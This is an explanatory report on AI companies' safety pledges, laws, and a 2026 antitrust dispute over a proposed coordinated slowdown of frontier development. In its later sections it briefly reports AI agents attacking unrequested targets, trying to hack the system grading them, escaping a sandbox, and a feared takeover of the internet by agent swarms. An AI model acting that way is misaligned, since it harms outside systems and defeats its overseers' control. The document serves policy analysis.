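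First, the thresholds had turned out to be unclear. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with people took so long that a stronger model was out before they ended. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, a single company could not provide the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that nobody could yet protect model weights against the most capable state hackers.

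Anthropic could have kept the old promise on paper by defining the later safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it says it rejected this because it would have defeated the policy's purpose. An Anthropic executive told TIME more bluntly, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The other companies' frameworks reflect the same concern. OpenAI's allows it to adjust its safeguards in response to the risks of other companies' models if it says so publicly, does not raise the overall risk of severe harm and remains more protective than those companies.

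Anthropic's reasons are plausible, but most of them were foreseeable in 2023. The company expected from the start that some later safeguards would be beyond its power, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. It originally pledged to hold back whatever its rivals did, but withdrew that pledge before it had to act on it. The newer promises depend partly on what competitors do, which makes them easier to escape.

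The blogger Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. It is less clear whether the company also broke the Seoul promise, which makes no exception for competition but lets companies revise their approach if they publicly explain why. Anthropic explained its changes at length. Its new policy also added some checks, including risk reports every three to six months and, in certain cases, review by outside experts.

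The Future of Life Institute campaigns as well as assesses. It organised the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, and one of its indicators gives credit for endorsing its own 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the graders include several prominent researchers and advocates with significant concerns about advanced AI. It also quotes Mistral's objection that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. These are good reasons to be cautious about the exact grades, but they matter less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare the old and new policies, and Anthropic announced its own change.

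According to the indicator about the superintelligence statement, Z.ai's chief executive was the only head of a graded company to endorse the ban. But Z.ai hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

### What the meetings added

The nine companies in the index fall into four groups. The table gives their grades for safety frameworks.

| Group | Companies | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| Had a framework before signing in Seoul | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | B−, C+, C |
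| Signed, then published a first framework | Meta, xAI | C−, D |
| Signed but published none | Z.ai, Mistral | D−, F |
| Did not sign | Alibaba, DeepSeek | D−, F |

The best frameworks came out before the Seoul summit, so it doesn't deserve credit for creating them. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023 and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind published its own on 17 May 2024, four days before the companies announced their commitments, so the summit may have determined when it came out. Anthropic says its policy encouraged the other two, which is plausible, although the company has an interest in saying so. The earlier Bletchley summit may also have helped, because Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies beforehand.

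Seoul probably had more effect on Meta and xAI. Neither had a framework when it signed, and Meta published one a week before the deadline. Microsoft and Amazon, which the index does not cover, did the same. These companies might have written frameworks eventually to satisfy European regulators, but so many releases in the same few days suggest that the summit's deadline mattered. It did not work on the two signatories that published nothing, which got the same grades as the two companies that never signed.

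This comparison covers too few companies to prove much. Both companies that did not sign are Chinese, as is one of the two signatories that published nothing, so differences between countries may explain part of the pattern. Chinese developers also face their own government's rules on registration and content, which do not require them to publish such a framework.

The White House meeting had one fairly clear result, the Frontier Model Forum. The companies promised to set up or join a body for sharing safety practices, and within days Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum. They must have discussed it beforehand, but the promise gave them a reason to launch it that week. In 2025 the Forum's members agreed to tell each other about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and new abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum said in February 2026 that members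 had shared such information, but not which companies had shared what. If the exchange works as described, direct rivals have changed how they deal with each other, though sharing this information responsibly may require keeping it secret.

### From promise to law

Some of the promises are now law. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must set out thresholds for catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company will use, and how it will review those safeguards before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company. California can fine a company up to $1 million for not following its framework. New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois contain similar requirements.

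In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary code explains how they can show they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, even though it had made the Seoul commitments. The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show another way that it complies.

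The meetings did not start either law. Before the Seoul meeting, EU negotiators had already agreed on the main terms of the AI Act, in December 2023, and a California senator had introduced an earlier safety bill, in February 2024, which the governor later vetoed. Anthropic says that company policies like its own informed the rules in California, New York and the EU. The similarities between the policies and the rules support this, and the oil industry's voluntary standard influenced regulation in much the same way. By the time SB 53 passed, most of the large American developers had already written the kind of document it required, which probably made the law easier to pass and cheaper to obey.

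The laws on reporting accidents go further than the companies' promises. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. New York allows 72 hours for most incidents, and the EU code allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm. In the index's survey in spring 2026, OpenAI said it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body, even though California law already required it to report critical safety incidents.

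The promise to stop has survived less well. Under the EU code, companies should decide whether to go ahead based on whether the risks are acceptable, but they can first define "acceptable" themselves. California lets developers choose their own thresholds and change them later, as long as they publish the revised framework with their reasons. A developer there can therefore drop a promise to stop without breaking the law, but could be fined for breaking one that is still in its framework. That may tempt companies to promise less. Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance framework for regulators alongside its more ambitious voluntary policy.

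## What did rival AI chiefs agree to in September 2026, and what followed?

On 12 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, spoke publicly in favour of slowing AI development. Seventeen days later their companies, joined by Meta and Nvidia, signed a two-page text at the White House in which they promised more checks on advanced models but not slower development. Competition law and President Trump's opposition to limits on AI help explain why the text did not include a slowdown.

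### From the break-ins to a call to slow down

Anthropic had raised the idea before the summer's security incidents. According to Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), by June the company's research institute had written about AI that could design its own successor, and had said Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

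In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed a short public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask their employers to slow down. Their reason for asking the government was that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The invented developers Alder and Birch had the same problem, since neither could risk holding back alone.

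That month OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described a swarm of AI agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. By 11 September the subject was hard to avoid in Washington. Hendrix (2026), in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, opened a panel there by reading out recent headlines, including reports that Iran had used an Anthropic model to target American warships and that more AI researchers were calling for a slowdown.

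Amodei published his essay the next day. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. An extra year or two now, he argued, could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. His plan had three steps:

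1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training, and his outline of the three steps included no figure for how fast progress should be.

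OpenAI's Sam Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all agreed the same day, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, revealed that his company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Their cooperation therefore began before the essay. The break-in at Hugging Face is a more likely trigger, since it came before those weeks and gave each company a reason to ask what the others knew.

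### Slowing down alone and slowing down together

The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Suppose an AI company, Alder, postpones a model by six weeks because its safety team has found a problem, and a rival, Birch, reads the announcement and postpones its own model. Neither has broken the law, because each decided for itself. If their chief executives had agreed beforehand that both companies would wait, the same two delays could be illegal.

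Courts usually judge agreements between competitors by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output, and Felstead thinks a court might treat a joint pause as one of these. Even if it did not, the companies might struggle to defend a pause on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow competitors to argue that competition itself is dangerous.

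The law therefore makes it risky for the companies to reassure each other. In the stag hunt, Alder holds back only if it is at least two-thirds confident that Birch will too. Commitments, inspections and penalties would all make Alder more confident, but Felstead points out that they would also prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. He considers a compromise in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

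### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, which left subscribers with less for their money. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that they want a jury trial, an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss).

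The plaintiffs argue that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", citing Amodei's essay as the proposal, the other leaders' replies as the acceptance, and Lehane's remarks as the confirmation. They have no leaked emails or insiders, which plaintiffs in such cases often rely on. The complaint also cites the July statement, whose line about competitive pressure is useful to the plaintiffs because courts may infer an agreement when companies do something that would have hurt any one of them acting alone.

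Amodei had written that the government should mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them by issuing a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied two days later that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew about the legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

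The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may lobby for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also thinks that AI "could kill us all", but he objects to leaving safety to private agreements between the companies that profit from it.

An obvious weakness in the case is that supporting a proposal on social media is not the same as promising to carry it out. Amodei's belief that some coordination needed government support also suggests that he did not think the deal was already done. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel conduct alone is not enough for a case to proceed, so a complaint must contain facts that suggest an agreement. But an agreement need not be a formal contract, and non-binding statements may be enough for an antitrust court.

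By 3 October the court had not certified a class, so the four plaintiffs could not yet represent other subscribers, according to Levine's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (2026). Whatever the outcome, the suit gives the companies' lawyers a reason to keep any discussion of the pace of AI development out of meetings with rivals.

### Asking for an exemption

In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill to exempt some safety cooperation between AI developers from antitrust law. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill.

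The companies' request met suspicion. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller developer Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name". Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, by early October the companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, and the administration had called this "moat-digging".

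Critics have good reason to be wary, because a limit on progress would tend to protect whoever was ahead when it began. That is also a reason to make any exemption narrow. A company can warn a rival about a dangerous flaw without either slowing down, and this does little to protect a market leader.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, questioned antitrust experts in November. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the authorities. They suggested, for example, that companies could describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. This would help with federal prosecutors, but subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue.

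Two solutions would be firmer. Felstead argues that the cleanest would be a law requiring developers to stop at set levels of danger, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, argue that a state government could authorise safety cooperation without help from Congress. The Supreme Court has long exempted private conduct from federal antitrust law if a state clearly authorises it and actively supervises it. That supervision would allow a public official to block deals that suited only the companies.

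### What the Frontier Model Forum can share

The companies could already discuss some dangers through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members share warnings about flaws, threats and dangerous new abilities. Amazon and Meta had joined its four founders in 2024.

These subjects carry different legal risks. If OpenAI finds a prompt that gets around its safeguards and warns Anthropic, both can fix their models without learning each other's commercial plans. A warning about a new ability is riskier because it may reveal what a company is about to release. If one member told another that it would postpone its next model if the other did the same, that would be close to the agreement the subscribers allege.

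Lehane compared safety cooperation to the airline industry, where competitors may share sensitive safety information. The Obama administration made clear that companies may exchange information to defend against cyberattacks, and some experts think that much of what AI developers want to discuss is already legal for the same reason. But *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from cooperating even when it is clearly beneficial. The Forum can therefore help members respond to a problem like the Hugging Face attack, but it is poorly suited to agreements on the pace of AI development.

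### The accord of 29 September

Trump met the companies' leaders at the White House on 29 September, eleven days after the lawsuit. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

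Mascellino calls the agreement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Both describe the same document, with the same six companies and four points. Most news reports call it the accord. Trump also signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

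The idea seems to have come from Meta. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. If that is right, the companies and the White House turned an idea into a signed text in about a week, which would help explain why it is so short.

The accord describes four layers of oversight:

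1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including any risk that it could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. The company also makes sure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
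4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. They got part of what Amodei had asked for, a government willing to bring them together, but not the antitrust waiver. An agreement to test models properly is much easier to defend legally than an agreement to build them slowly. Trump was also unlikely to sign a text that limited the pace of development, because he had described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

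The auditors also have a different job from the evaluators in Amodei's essay. He wanted outside evaluators placed in each company to verify its commitments and report incidents. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the company's board, and nothing in the four layers requires anyone to publish the results. If Alder's auditor finds that Alder has kept every promise, Birch learns nothing. The accord may make each company more careful, but it does little to convince any of them that their rivals are too.

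### A first step, or rules that companies wrote for themselves?

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also compared it to a constitution, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. The accord sets no penalties. Vice President J.D. Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

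Critics had objected to self-regulation before the accord existed. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He did not think the industry should police itself, however sincere Amodei might be. After the signing, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Zuckerberg's reported role strengthens the criticism because it suggests that a company helped shape the promises it then signed.

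Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves questions about governance unanswered. The accord's text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Defenders can also argue that the realistic alternative that autumn was nothing, because legislation was stalled. In September, Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Senate Majority Leader John Thune had said that passing anything soon would be "challenging", and Trump opposed legislation.

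This argument is weaker because the promises were not new to everyone who signed. Anthropic had committed to outside evaluators on 12 September, and OpenAI was already backing the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would make the largest developers accept independent audits. For those two companies, the accord mostly repeated an existing position. The other signatories probably took on more, and the independent board committee may have been new to several of them.

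The accord could also weaken the case for a law, as the oil industry's voluntary standard did. But this is harder to judge than it was with oil, because the AI companies have supported regulation. OpenAI was lobbying for compulsory audits two weeks before it agreed to voluntary ones.

### The December deadlines

Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). The group adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). On 3 December it met the six companies, and they agreed on deadlines for promises that had none. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's first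 report, which still called the accord "nonbinding". The table is based on Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

| What each company should do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
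| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The task force deserves most of the credit for the dates. The companies had been free to set their own dates since September, but all six named the same ones on the day they met officials. This also shows an advantage of repeated meetings, since a single signing ceremony would have left the promises without dates.

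It is much less clear that the meeting will change what the companies do. They gave themselves four weeks to hire an auditor, which is very little time to find one, agree on its access and sign a contract, so some of them had probably begun already. Anthropic had promised something more demanding in September, and a company with an existing safety team may only have to give that team a new task. Self-interest explains these companies' actions at least as well as the meeting does, because the deadlines let them take public credit for work already under way.

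Stan notes that the agreement sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, give it documents but no access to the model, and still meet the target. Companies need only "aim" to hold the board meeting on time, so a company that misses the date has arguably kept its commitment.

Ferguson, the FTC chairman who had been suspicious in September, attended the December meeting as one of the task force's vice chairs. His agency can sue companies that deceive consumers, so it might act against a company that falsely advertises that it has been audited. Nobody has said it will, and Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

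### OpenAI's pauses

Fortune reported on 26 September that OpenAI's agents had escaped the weekend before from a sandbox, a sealed environment for running AI safely, and that the company was pausing training for a second time. The escape explains the pause much better than the accord, which the companies signed three days later, too late to explain it. A company that does not know how its agents got out has a practical reason to stop training until it does, whatever its rivals are doing.

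Public pressure may have made it easier to make the decision, or at least to announce it. Altman had endorsed a slower pace two weeks earlier, so carrying on after another escape would have been embarrassing.

The company also had legal reasons to be careful. By the end of the month it faced a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and a second attack on an outside company would have been harder to excuse. The New York Times reported on 29 September that staff had raised security concerns months before the first attack and that executives had pressed for faster testing. If the report is right, OpenAI knew of a problem but changed course only after the damage was public.

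### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. The company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and continued its smaller-scale research.

Anthropic's six-week delay will probably have little effect on the field as a whole. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay. A small effect is to be expected when one company waits while its own research and its rivals' training continue. The estimate also supports Amodei's view that pacing needs coordination, the part of his plan that antitrust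 law makes hardest.

None of the meetings explains the delay well. The accord does not call for slower training, and the December deadlines came three days after the announcement. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The summer's break-ins probably mattered anyway, since he had given them as one of his two reasons for slowing down in September, but Anthropic had been discussing a slowdown since June. The company's own view of the risk is therefore the best explanation, and the lawsuit gave Anthropic another reason to act alone.

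Whether the delay served Anthropic's own interests is harder to assess. Karpf's suspicion that a slowdown would protect the leading company fits an industry-wide limit better than a delay that gives rivals six weeks to catch up. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and it warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its AI. A serious accident around the time of the sale could have cost it far more than waiting until January to start its next model.
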